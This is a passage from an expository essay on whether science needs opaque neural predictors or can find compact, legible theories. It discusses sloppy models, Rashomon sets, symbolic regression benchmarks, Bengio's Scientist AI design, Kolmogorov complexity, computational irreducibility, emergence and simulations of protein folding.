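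*The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) shows how a simplified model can fail when the measurements change. The 48-parameter EGFR model is a simplification that uses the Michaelis–Menten equation in place of the full reactions. It had fitted real data and correctly predicted the results of some new experiments. Other researchers then selected, from more than 160,000 candidates, five experiments that should determine all 48 parameters to within 10%.

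White and colleagues simulated those five experiments using a more detailed model with 70 parameters, then tried to fit the 48-parameter model to the results. An adequate model would have an error score of about 7,000, or one unit per data point, but the 48-parameter model never scored below 96,000. The new experiments had made some of its missing details matter, and the team estimated that an adequate model would need about 60 parameters.

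These data were simulated, but the team found a similar problem with real measurements of how well intestinal cells survive radiation. A six-parameter model of DNA repair fitted the original 19 experiments fairly well, with a model error estimated at 0.76 times the measurement error. With 16 more experiments, most chosen to determine the parameters more precisely, the estimate rose to 2.0 times. A model produced by the manifold boundary method leaves out details in the same way and could fail for the same reason, although neither test used one.

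Physicists often know in advance when a simplification will hold, because it depends on some quantity being small. Thermodynamics works for a litre of gas because random fluctuations are tiny in a system that large. White and colleagues point out that this is often hard to predict for sloppy models. Their eigenvalues are spread fairly evenly, so no clear gap separates the details that matter from those that don't, and a new experiment can make the next detail important.

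The lack of a gap between scales also makes turbulence difficult, since its eddies come in a continuous range of sizes. A coarse theory is sometimes still possible without that gap. Fluctuations at a critical point also come in every size, but renormalization can handle them because the system looks statistically alike at each scale. Some cellular automata, grid-based programs that can be very hard to predict in detail, also have workable coarse descriptions. Machta and colleagues accept that scientists cannot coarsen models so systematically in many other fields. In biology, a small detail can also have large effects. Changing a single amino acid in haemoglobin can cause sickle-cell disease, and a theory that averaged over amino acids would miss this.

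### Many good models, one of them simple

The statistical argument starts from the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally good models, which Breiman used as an argument against data modelling. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2025) uses it to challenge his belief that accurate models usually have to be complicated. She argues that if there are many good models, some are likely to be simple enough to read.

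*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a chosen class whose training error is at most a small amount θ above the lowest in that class.

Rashomon set = {models f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ}

If the lowest error rate is 10% and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error rate of 11% or less. The argument also assumes that every complicated model has a simple one close to it, as a gentle curve has a straight line close to it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include everything within that distance of some complicated model, it must include a simple model too. The assumption can fail. No straight line comes close to separating the black squares of a chessboard from the white ones, although many complicated models can separate them.

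Noise strengthens the case for simple theories because it makes small differences between models less important. Suppose that replacing a curve with a straight line adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. If random variation in the outcome contributes 1, the line's error is only 1% higher than the curve's. If random variation contributes 0.0001, the line's error is 101 times the curve's. Noise also makes complicated models more likely to fit chance patterns in the sample, which leads researchers to use simpler classes of model. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) compared decision trees and linear models of different complexity on 19 data sets and found that good models make up a larger share of the simpler classes.

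Semenova and colleagues tested 52 data sets from a public repository, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In every case, extra complexity at first reduced the error on the training data. Beyond a certain point the error hardly changed, while good models became a smaller share of the model class. They suggest choosing a model near that turning point. They also offer an easy test of whether a readable model is worth looking for. If several very different machine-learning methods have about the same accuracy, the set of good models, called the Rashomon set, is probably large.

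Rudin came to this view through applied work. From 2007 she helped predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records that included dispatchers' typed notes and details of cables dating back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability. The power company's engineers could understand the simpler model, so they could spot problems in the data, and fixing these made the predictions more accurate.

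She also argues that Breiman's comparison of single decision trees with random forests was unfair. His program, CART, built each tree one split at a time and never searched for the best tree overall. Modern programs can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes. Some of the accuracy loss that Breiman attributed to readable models may therefore have come from CART's search method.

Rudin accepts that the argument may be weaker where there is little noise, as in image recognition, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair and enormous neural networks dominate. Breiman's forests improved accuracy much more in recognizing letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, than in predicting diabetes. Predicting protein structure and the energies of materials is more like recognizing letters. An amino acid sequence largely determines a protein's usual shape, and the positions of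 the atoms determine a material's energy, so the argument from noise gives little reason to expect a simple model to match a complicated one.

### Formulas against standard machine learning

Symbolic regression offers a more direct test, because researchers can compare its formulas with other predictors on the same data. In SRBench, a large 2021 benchmark, William La Cava and colleagues ran 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 standard machine-learning methods on 252 problems. On 122 of these, the methods had no target formula to recover, and the researchers compared them on accuracy and model size. Operon, one of the programs in Desmond's bell-curve test, ranked first for accuracy, ahead of random forests and boosted trees, and its models were far smaller.

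That result supports Rudin, though less strongly than it first appears. About half of the 122 data sets were generated from a known family of formulas, which may have favoured programs that search for formulas. Operon's formulas were also often dozens of nodes long, so being smaller than a forest did not always make them legible.

In a 2025 update, *Call for Action*, Guilherme Imai Aldeia and colleagues tested nearly twice as many methods and found that none was best on every data set. Anyone who tries only one method may therefore overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using a short formula. *LLM-SRBench*, another 2025 benchmark, tested whether systems built on language models could discover scientific equations rather than recall memorised ones. The best system at the time found the correct formula in only 31.5% of cases. Every problem had a correct formula, so these failures came from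 the search.

Most of the evidence for both Rudin's argument and symbolic regression comes from tables with few columns, though short equations can compete elsewhere, as one for cloud cover does. The columns in a table are usually meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, because somebody has already decided what to measure. A protein sequence or a weather map doesn't come with these quantities already chosen, and finding the right ones may be the hardest part of finding a theory.

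## The case for legible theories with neural-network inference

Breiman and Rudin disagree about how much accuracy a readable model loses, but both compare it with an opaque predictor that does the same job. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a Scientist AI in which short theories describe how the world works and a large neural network, as opaque as it needs to be, computes what those theories imply. If this design succeeds, a domain could have a legible theory even when computing its implications requires an opaque network.

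### The world model and the inference machine

The design pairs a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates candidate theories to explain a set of observations. Each theory is a causal model made up of statements in ordinary or formal language and claims about which of them cause which. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X.

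The theories consist of statements because a statement is either true or false, and so has a probability of being true. If an argument has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, each assuming that the earlier steps hold, the whole argument holds with a probability of 0.648. An ordinary language model's probabilities are less useful for this calculation because they also depend on how likely people are to choose particular words.

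Even with a good theory, answering a question can take an enormous amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but harder to work backwards from wet grass to rain, because snow or a sprinkler could also have wetted the grass. An exact answer requires adding up every combination of conditions that the question leaves out, and thirty yes-or-no conditions have about a billion combinations. The inference machine learns to approximate this sum, so most of the computation happens during training and each answer is then quick.

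### Weighing theories by length and fit

The world model should produce each theory in proportion to its posterior probability, which depends on the theory's length and how well it fits the data.

posterior probability ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The first factor is the prior, the weight a theory has before anyone looks at the data. Each extra bit of length halves it. A theory of 110 bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of a theory of 100 bits, so it must make the data 1,024 times more probable to end up with equal weight. If it makes each independent measurement 1% more probable, that takes about 700 measurements. Enough data can justify a long theory because the advantage from accuracy grows with every measurement while the penalty for length stays fixed.

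The inference machine approximates the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of relying on the single best theory. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a 40% chance that a treatment is harmful while the other gives 2%, the answer should be 21%. Ordinary training can settle on either theory and return an overconfident answer. Breiman's 32 different networks with about the same error show how easily that could happen.

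Bengio and colleagues expect the theories the prior favours to be readable, because scientists' explanations also tend to be concise causal mechanisms. But the prior favours short theories, and short theories are not always legible, as Desmond's six-symbol formula for the early universe showed. A theory's length also depends on the language it is written in, and the paper leaves the choice of language open.

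### Rules that are shorter than their consequences

The design's central premise is that describing how the world works takes far fewer bits than answering questions about it. In the board game Go, nine rules that fit on one page of code determine which moves are legal. No computer can work out perfect play from them, and playing at a human level or better takes a comparatively large neural network, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. The equations of physics are also short, but calculating a molecule's properties from them exactly is usually infeasible, so scientists use computationally intensive simulations or large neural networks.

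In both examples, the governing rule is compact but the shortcut is not. The premise therefore fits well with the success of opaque predictors such as AlphaFold2. A network with 93 million parameters may be a good way to compute what physics implies about a protein, but its size is weak evidence about the length of the physical laws.

In an earlier essay, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu observe that a large network can easily overfit when real data are limited, which is a reason to keep the world model compact. The inference machine can be very large because it can learn from artificial examples that the world model generates. AlphaGo similarly learned from games generated with the rules of Go, not only from records of human games. Real data are then needed only to identify the right theories, and the accuracy of the inference machine depends on how much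 computation its developers have available.

The need for exact training examples can still be a severe limit. No supercomputer can faithfully simulate the most turbulent industrial flows, so nobody can generate such examples for them. The training methods that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, such as generative flow networks, avoid part of the problem because they can learn from a formula that scores any proposed answer, without a list of correct answers. This helps when scoring an answer is much easier than finding it.

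Go is also an unusually favourable example because the programmers already knew the rules. The paper acknowledges that methods with a separate world model dominate in games and simulated environments, where somebody supplies the model, but have generally been less successful where the system has to learn it. The symbolic regression programs that missed the bell curve showed that even a short rule can be hard to find.

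### Why chemistry and biology have their own theories

Bengio and colleagues explain why a system that favours short theories would use chemistry and biology as well as physics, even though the laws of physics are so short. To weigh a theory, the system has to use the inference machine to estimate how probable the theory makes the data. When a theory takes too much computation to apply, the estimate is poor and usually too low, so the theory loses weight even if it is true.

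Suppose that quantum mechanics, calculated exactly, would give the measured property of a large molecule a probability of 0.9, but the best feasible approximation gives it only 0.01. A chemical rule of thumb gives it 0.5. That is 50 times higher than the approximation, which offsets between five and six bits of extra length. After 20 independent measurements like this, the rule could be 112 bits longer than the quantum theory and still have more weight. For small molecules, where the quantum calculation is feasible, the quantum theory would have the advantage. Similarly, biological theories replace chemical ones as systems get larger, though they predict more abstract properties and not the state of every particle.

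Bengio and colleagues' account differs from the explanation based on renormalization, in which the details stop affecting the large-scale result. In their account, the details may still matter, but including them takes too much computation. They accept that chemical theories are less accurate than exact quantum calculations would be.

When computation is limited, any approximation that takes little computation is useful, whether or not people can read it. A trained neural network can also predict a molecule's properties quickly. Limited computation is therefore a reason to want something other than quantum mechanics for large molecules, but it doesn't show that a chemical theory would do better than the network. In this design, only the penalty for length counts against the network.

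### Where only machine learning has worked

Bengio and colleagues consider domains where current theories are inadequate and people have only managed to fit the data with machine learning. They claim that, in these domains, their approach can be much more interpretable than a single large network trained end to end, with "as strong or stronger predictive power."

Bengio and colleagues' main argument is that the world model can break a theory into many small mechanisms, each linking a few variables to their direct causes. Some mechanisms may need a complicated numerical formula, but a person could still see how they fit together. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure by blocking an enzyme. A person could follow that explanation even if predicting how strongly a given molecule blocks the enzyme takes a long formula. Bengio and colleagues also expect such a theory to generalise better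 than one large network, because it separates the causes from one another and from the machinery that computes answers.

They allow for cases where no such theory can be found. The world model could then specify the parameters of a specialised machine-learning predictor and use that predictor as the theory. They call this "a solution of last resort" because the result would not be very compact. The prior would favour any shorter theory that explained the data equally well.

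The design allows learned predictors as a last resort, so it could in principle predict as well as any of them. This makes the claim about predictive power easier to defend. But where the design has to use a learned predictor, it loses most of the gain in legibility. It can match the accuracy of learned predictors and be much more legible only if a reasonably compact theory exists and the system can find it.

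The clause is also vague about theories that are nearly as accurate as a network. The length prior gives a way to compare the two. At 16 bits per parameter, AlphaFold2's 93 million parameters take up about 1.5 billion bits. Suppose a very short theory of protein structure needed 100 more bits than the network to describe each known structure. With 170,000 structures, the network would save 17 million bits, far fewer than its own length. With more than 15 million structures, the network would have the greater weight. The prior therefore helps legible theories least when data are plentiful, which is also when opaque predictors tend to do best.

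Even this calculation may overstate the penalty on the network, because a program that trains a network can be much shorter than a list of its parameters. If such a program counts as a theory, a short theory could produce a very opaque predictor.

The claim concerns a design, and the paper reports no large-scale test of it. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which neural networks generated causal models roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. But those theories covered specific domains and were short enough for networks much smaller than frontier AI systems to generate. Bengio and colleagues say it "remains to be shown" how the methods can scale further.

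They also say the search might fail, because finding good theories is like looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, which gives the height only where one stands. A system can learn where mountains tend to be, but it can't be sure it hasn't missed one. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses. This ensures that it considers them, but it helps least in domains where nobody has proposed an adequate theory.

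### Legible theories and opaque answers

A Scientist AI with legible theories would still give many answers that people could not fully follow. If a question listed all the direct causes of an event, the relevant mechanism would be enough to predict it, and a person could check the reasoning. But most questions leave out some causes or ask about something only indirectly related to the evidence, so the inference machine must take an approximate average over everything left unstated. Bengio and colleagues accept that such answers will generally remain uninterpretable, and compare them to a physicist's quick sense of how water will flow, which the physicist may be unable to put into words despite knowing the theory.

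The proposal aims to let users question any part of an explanation and get more detail. This could make an important answer much easier to check, but a readable explanation of the causes doesn't make the network's calculation readable. An engineer could understand every term of the Navier–Stokes equations and still have to test a network's prediction of drag against experiments.

In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio gives more detail about how the theories would remain readable. A latent variable affects the data but is not directly observed. In many statistical models, it is just a number, and researchers have to guess what it stands for. Bengio proposes naming each latent variable with a statement in natural language. If somebody has written a claim, for example, one latent variable is whether the claim is true. The system could then estimate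 the probability of statements it had never seen, much as language models can handle new sentences made from familiar words.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea as part of a safety case for the design. A network called the Explainer suggests latent statements that might bear on a question, and a second network, the Predictor, estimates the probability that each is true. The Predictor can answer the question directly or average over the suggested statements. For example, it might give a 70% probability that a drug blocks a certain enzyme. If the drug has an 80% chance of working when it blocks the enzyme and a 10% chance when it doesn't, the average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. The user can read the statement about the enzyme along with the answer.

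The Predictor can answer directly without using any such statement. If it directly gave the drug a 90% chance of working, the statement about the enzyme would not explain that answer. The design's training objective penalises such inconsistencies, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that a predictor with this fault gives different answers depending on how someone breaks down the question. But agreement between the two numbers would not make the network's own calculation readable. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes causal knowledge as initially implicit in the network that estimates probabilities. The other network draws out the relevant parts as statements people can inspect. On this account, much of the world model may remain unreadable until someone asks about it.

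The statements also have to mean what they appear to mean. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of a latent variable would drift during training. A variable labelled "the drug blocks the enzyme" might start to represent something else that happens to predict the data. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden meaning would usually make the data harder to compress, because the same words have to fit measurements, translations and claims from many sources. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the system gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations of a statement.

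## Can a system have no compact law?

Bengio and colleagues would fall back on a learned predictor in domains where the search for a compact theory fails. The claim that a domain has no compact law can mean four things. The system may follow no short governing rule. It may follow a short rule, but predicting it takes about as much computation as running it. It may have no short effective theory at the scale people care about. Or it may have a short law that nobody can learn from the available data. None of these alone would give a neural network an advantage over a readable theory.

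### No short governing rule

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The choice of programming language changes the figure by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for long strings.

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. Yet the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that nobody can prove that a particular long string has no short program. Suppose that such proofs existed for strings that need more than a million bits. A programmer could then write a program that checks every possible proof in order, stops at the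 first one showing that a string needs more than a million bits, and prints that string. The program would need only a proof-checker and the number one million, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. The printed string would then have a program shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof.

The same argument works for any length above some threshold. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threshold is often no more than a few thousand bits. AlphaFold2's parameters take up about 1.5 billion bits, so there is no hope of a general proof that a description of that size is the shortest possible.

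Failing to find a short program is also weak evidence that none exists. Computers can make "random" numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The program is short, but if modern cryptography is sound, nobody without the key can tell its output from coin flips in a practical amount of time.

A system that takes a long description can still have a simple law. A record of a million fair coin flips takes about a million bits, but the theory that the coin is fair takes one line. Only the structured part of a description counts as a law.

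It is hard to argue that proteins, materials and weather have no short governing rule, because the equations of quantum mechanics and fluid flow are short. Even the swirls of two mixing fluids have low Kolmogorov complexity if they start from a simple state, because a short program could simulate them from the equations. The practical difficulty is the computation, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run.

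### A short rule with no shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome much faster than running it step by step. His standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, coloured black (1) or white (0), that all change at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and each pattern has two possible outcomes, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. This is rule 30, whose outcomes spell 30 in binary:

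| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From a single black cell, rule 30 produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001, and much of the pattern soon looks random. Rule 128 is far easier to predict. It makes a cell black only if the cell and both its neighbours were black, so a run of black cells loses one from each end at every step. For a run of m cells, the formula m − 2t is a shortcut because it gives the number left after t steps without simulating each step.

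Irreducibility differs from chaos because an irreducible process is slow to predict even for someone who knows the starting state exactly. Irreducibility is also hard to prove. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. The irreducibility of rule 30 is a conjecture.

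A neural network is also a computation, so, like an equation, it can't predict the outcome of an irreducible process without working through its steps. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram (2024) tested this by training a network of 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million histories of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide, to predict the second half of each history from the first. The network predicted simple regions correctly but complicated ones only roughly. It improved with training, but the improvement seemed to be levelling off. Another network, trained on the paths of three bodies attracting one another by gravity, did fairly well on simple paths and worse on complicated ones.

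Wolfram counts the three-body result as evidence of irreducibility, but it is weak evidence because a network can fail even where a shortcut exists. In the same essay, he trained small networks on part of a sine curve, which describes a weight bouncing on a spring and has a one-line formula. The networks reproduced that part but failed to continue it. He also accepts that better engineering could dramatically improve his results.

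Wolfram argues that every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, meaning aspects that take little computation to predict, and that scientists mostly study these. In Rule 30, for example, a pattern that starts from a single black cell is always 2t + 1 cells wide after t steps, however disorderly it is inside. He suspects that neural networks have found unfamiliar pockets in protein folding. A formula and a network can both use a pocket, so which one does better depends on how long a description the pocket needs.

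### No short theory at the scale of interest

Large systems often behave in ways their parts do not, which scientists call emergence. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that simple laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and "reconstruct the universe".

His main examples concern symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top, and the laws of quantum mechanics are symmetric between the pyramid and its mirror image. The nitrogen passes through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule is symmetric too. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape but heavier atoms, and nobody has observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips in practice, so chemists treat it as permanently left- or right-handed. The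 laws are still symmetric, but their symmetry no longer helps to describe the molecule.

Anderson also pointed out that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, 30 years before anyone explained it. He argued that each level of organisation has its own laws and concepts, which researchers have to discover at that level. For example, according to the review *Emergence* (2025), the equations of thermodynamics completely describe processes involving equilibrium states, and using them requires no knowledge of atoms or the forces between them.

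*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) strengthened Anderson's case with a proof about the Ising model, the simplified magnet that physicists use to explain renormalization. Gu and colleagues designed infinite magnets whose lowest-energy state records the history of a cellular automaton row by row, and can therefore encode any computation. They then amplified the result until it determined the average magnetisation. No algorithm can calculate that magnetisation for every such magnet, because such an algorithm could also answer questions about computer programs that no algorithm can answer. The proof needs an infinite grid, since a computer could in principle check every arrangement of the spins in a finite magnet. Many particular magnets also have simple solutions.

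Israeli and Goldenfeld investigated whether a system can have a simple large-scale theory when its details are unpredictable. They grouped the cells of each elementary automaton into blocks of N and calculated how every possible set of three neighbouring blocks determines the middle block N steps later. They looked for a way to replace each block with a single symbol so that the middle block's next symbol depends only on the three current symbols, not on the detail they omit. If they found one, they could run a coarser automaton in place of the original and always get the right symbols.

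Rule 146, a cellular automaton, produces seemingly random patterns but has an exact large-scale law with a shortcut. It makes a cell black only if the cell and its two neighbours were 111, 100 or 001 in the previous row, where 1 is black. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all its cells are black. Two neighbouring black cells can come from either 1111 or 1001. Three in a row can come only from 11111, because extending 1001 by a cell in either direction adds a white cell to the next row. By the same reasoning, five black cells in a row come only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when all nine cells in it and its two neighbouring blocks were black at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

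The law predicts little. If the starting colours are random, one block in 8 is black at first, one in 512 after three steps, and about one in 33,000 after six. From then on, the law correctly predicts that almost no blocks are black, but it leaves out all the finer patterns, which keep changing.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that they failed only because they lacked the computing power. There are 65,534 ways to sort blocks of four cells into black and white, and more than four billion ways for blocks of five.

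Even rule 110 has a coarse theory, despite being irreducible. The pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If a block of five cells counts as black only when it is 01010, every block is white from the next step onwards. This law is exact but almost useless. Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked for descriptions of rule 110 that left out only details with no lasting effect. With blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks, which left nearly 3,000 symbols. They had more success with a 14-state automaton that can also carry out any computation. One version of it has a four-state coarse theory that tracks only three kinds of lasting structure.

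Israeli and Goldenfeld expect almost every automaton to have a coarse theory at a large enough scale. The table of outcomes for large blocks is enormous, but a short program can generate it by running the original rule, so the table has many regularities. In their tests on randomly generated rules, the chance of finding a coarse theory approached certainty as the bound on the table's Kolmogorov complexity fell relative to the table's size. They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complex a physical system is. They also required the coarse theories to be exact, whereas an approximate theory might cover more of what people want to know.

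Most systems of this kind therefore probably have some coarse law, but it may not answer the question someone has. A weather forecaster who needs to know whether it will rain tomorrow can't switch to a different question just because it has a simple law.

### A short law that the data cannot reveal

A useful short law can also exist when the data contain too little evidence to identify it. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated data from known two-input formulas and added random noise. A program sampled possible formulas and chose the one that gave the shortest combined description of the formula and the data. Desmond also uses this principle.

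The program recovered the true formula when there was little noise. With a lot of noise, a trivial formula such as a constant gave a shorter description, and no method could have identified the true formula from the data alone. The change was abrupt. For one formula and 100 data points, rival formulas began to give shorter descriptions of some data sets when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6, and they did so for virtually all data sets when it was above 2.

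Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the noise at which the true formula can still win.

noise limit = spread of the formula's values / √(e^(C/N) − 1), where C = 2Δ + (k − 1) ln N

Here N is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters in the true formula, and Δ is how much longer that formula is than a constant, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose Δ is 20, or about 29 bits, and k is 3. With 100 data points, C is 49.2, and the noise limit is about 1.25 times the spread of the formula's values. With 400 points, the limit rises to about 2.7 times the spread. Enough data can overcome any finite amount of noise. The true limit may be lower, because the calculation compares the formula with only one alternative, the constant.

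The team trained a small neural network, with four hidden layers of ten units each, on the same data. With a lot of noise, both the network and the formula search predicted about as accurately as possible, even though the search had chosen the wrong formula. With little noise, the network's error stopped falling because interpolating between data points introduced errors that the true formula does not have. Near the transition, neither method predicted as well as possible.

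This comparison favours formulas, since every data set came from a formula and had at most 400 points. It still suggests that noise alone gives networks no advantage. When noise hides the true formula, knowing that formula would hardly improve predictions on similar data. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues leave open how well short formulas predict data that no short formula generated.

### Regularities that are long but learnable

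That open question includes the middle case, in which a system has regularities that let someone predict it without simulating every step, but writing them down takes something like millions of parameters rather than the ten that would be enough for a compact law. Opaque predictors can keep an advantage over the best legible theories only if such systems exist. English may be one, since Halevy, Norvig and Pereira described a grammar of it that runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete.

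In a small example with cellular automata, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three equally short rules. Rule 15 shifts the pattern one place to the right at each step and reverses its colours, so 48 steps amount to a shift of 48 places, and the models learned it quickly. They made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving as they used more computation, so it was the only one of the three rules for which learning a great deal improved a model's predictions.

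Finzi and colleagues call what the model learns epiplexity. They consider every program that can predict the data within a fixed amount of computation, and choose the one with the smallest total of its own length plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the number of correction bits measures what still looks random. Epiplexity is low when a compact shortcut predicts the data, and also when the data is pure noise, because no program predicts noise better than a short one that guesses at random.

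Researchers can roughly estimate epiplexity from a network's training record by adding up how far the error was above its final value at each symbol. For example, a network has absorbed about half a million bits if its error falls steadily from 2 bits per symbol to 1 over a million symbols and then stays there, and none if its error never falls.

A high epiplexity estimate measures how much one kind of network absorbed. It doesn't prove that the regularities need a long description, because a much shorter program might capture them too. The mathematical results are also modest. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues proved that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which is far slower than the growth seen in some natural data.

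Experiments can therefore test whether a scientific domain belongs to the middle case. An opaque predictor would have to beat the best legible theory by a wide margin on new data, using the same inputs. That would show that the outcome is at least partly predictable despite the noise. Accuracy should also keep improving as models grow from tens of parameters to millions. If it jumps at a particular short formula, as it does for kinetic energy, or levels off while models are still small, a compact law is probably enough.

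The search for a short theory must also be good enough that failing to find one is evidence that none exists. Researchers can test a search program on data generated from a known formula, with the same inputs, noise and sample size as the real data, and check that the program finds the formula. They can also look for a short formula that imitates the trained network. The network can supply as many noiseless examples as they want, so if no short formula comes close, noise and a lack of data can't be the reason. They should also try new variables and coarser descriptions. In the coin-flip experiment, counting heads captured far more of the pattern than the published theories did. Even after a thorough search, the conclusion that no short theory exists would be provisional, because nobody can try every short theory, and finding one that worked would overturn it.

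## Physical simulation and learned prediction of protein structure

A short rule governs protein folding, and a computer can apply it atom by atom, but for most proteins the best predictions come from a neural network that doesn't use it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, of 20 common kinds, and is usually a few hundred residues long. Most chains fold into one particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does.

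### Anfinsen's hypothesis and Levinthal's count

Around 1960, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein's amino acid sequence can contain all the information needed for it to fold. He used chemicals to unfold ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 residues, and to break the four bonds that hold its chain together. When he removed the chemicals, the enzyme refolded and worked again. The four bonds join eight residues, which could pair up in 105 ways, so chance could hardly explain the result.

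Anfinsen concluded that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy, a quantity that combines the energy of the chain and the surrounding water with their disorder. The difference in free energy between the folded and unfolded states, ΔG, determines what fraction of the molecules are folded at any moment.

folded molecules / unfolded molecules = e^(ΔG/RT)

At room temperature, RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole. A gap of 5 kilocalories per mole, which is typical of a fairly unstable protein, gives about 4,600 folded molecules for each unfolded one. That gap is about the energy of a few hydrogen bonds, but the chain and the water around it have thousands of such interactions, so a calculation with a small error in each can get the answer wrong.

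The hypothesis also gives no method for finding the lowest point. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find it by trying every shape. A chain of 100 links, each with three possible positions, has 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At ten trillion shapes a second, the search would take 1.6 × 10²⁷ years, roughly 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe. (Hassabis's figure of 10³⁰⁰ comes from Levinthal, who counted the angles more finely.) So proteins can't be searching at random. If each link kept the right position once it had found it, about 300 tries would be enough.

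### Simulating the atoms

Physical simulation starts with a force field, a formula for the force on each atom given the positions of the others. A computer uses Newton's second law to calculate how every atom moves over about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), then recalculates the forces and repeats. The steps must be this short because the fastest bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes 500 billion steps. In *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*, Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues (2010) observed that simulations had been too short to cover many biologically important changes.

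The same research group built a supercomputer, Anton, to run longer simulations. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues, 2011) used it to simulate 12 proteins of 10 to 80 residues, chosen mostly because they fold quickly. All the simulations used the same force field, and each was run near the protein's melting temperature, where the chain folds and unfolds repeatedly. Together they covered about 8 milliseconds and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events. For 8 of the 12 proteins, the typical simulated folded structure was within 2 ångströms of the experimental one. An ångström (Å) is a tenth of a nanometre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

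One of the original 12, the Engrailed homeodomain, did not stay folded, so the team replaced it with a related protein that did. The three proteins with the largest errors were all bundles of three helices, which suggests a small systematic fault in the force field.

The simulations also gave a readable account of how proteins avoid Levinthal's search. Short stretches of the right structure keep forming and dissolving in the unfolded chain. A few contacts between distant parts of the chain then hold some of these stretches in place, and the rest of the structure forms in a fairly regular order. The stretches that form most often in the unfolded chain tend to fold first. For 9 of the 11 proteins the team analysed this way, different pathways shared more than 60% of their correct contacts at any given stage. The other two each had two distinct routes, and Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues warn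 that larger proteins may have several.

The result did not depend on one force field. *Folding of Fourteen Small Proteins with a Residue Specific Force Field* (2014) describes successful folding of a set that included the same 12 proteins, with different parameters. Those parameters reproduce the statistics of known protein structures, so these physical simulations also drew on data.

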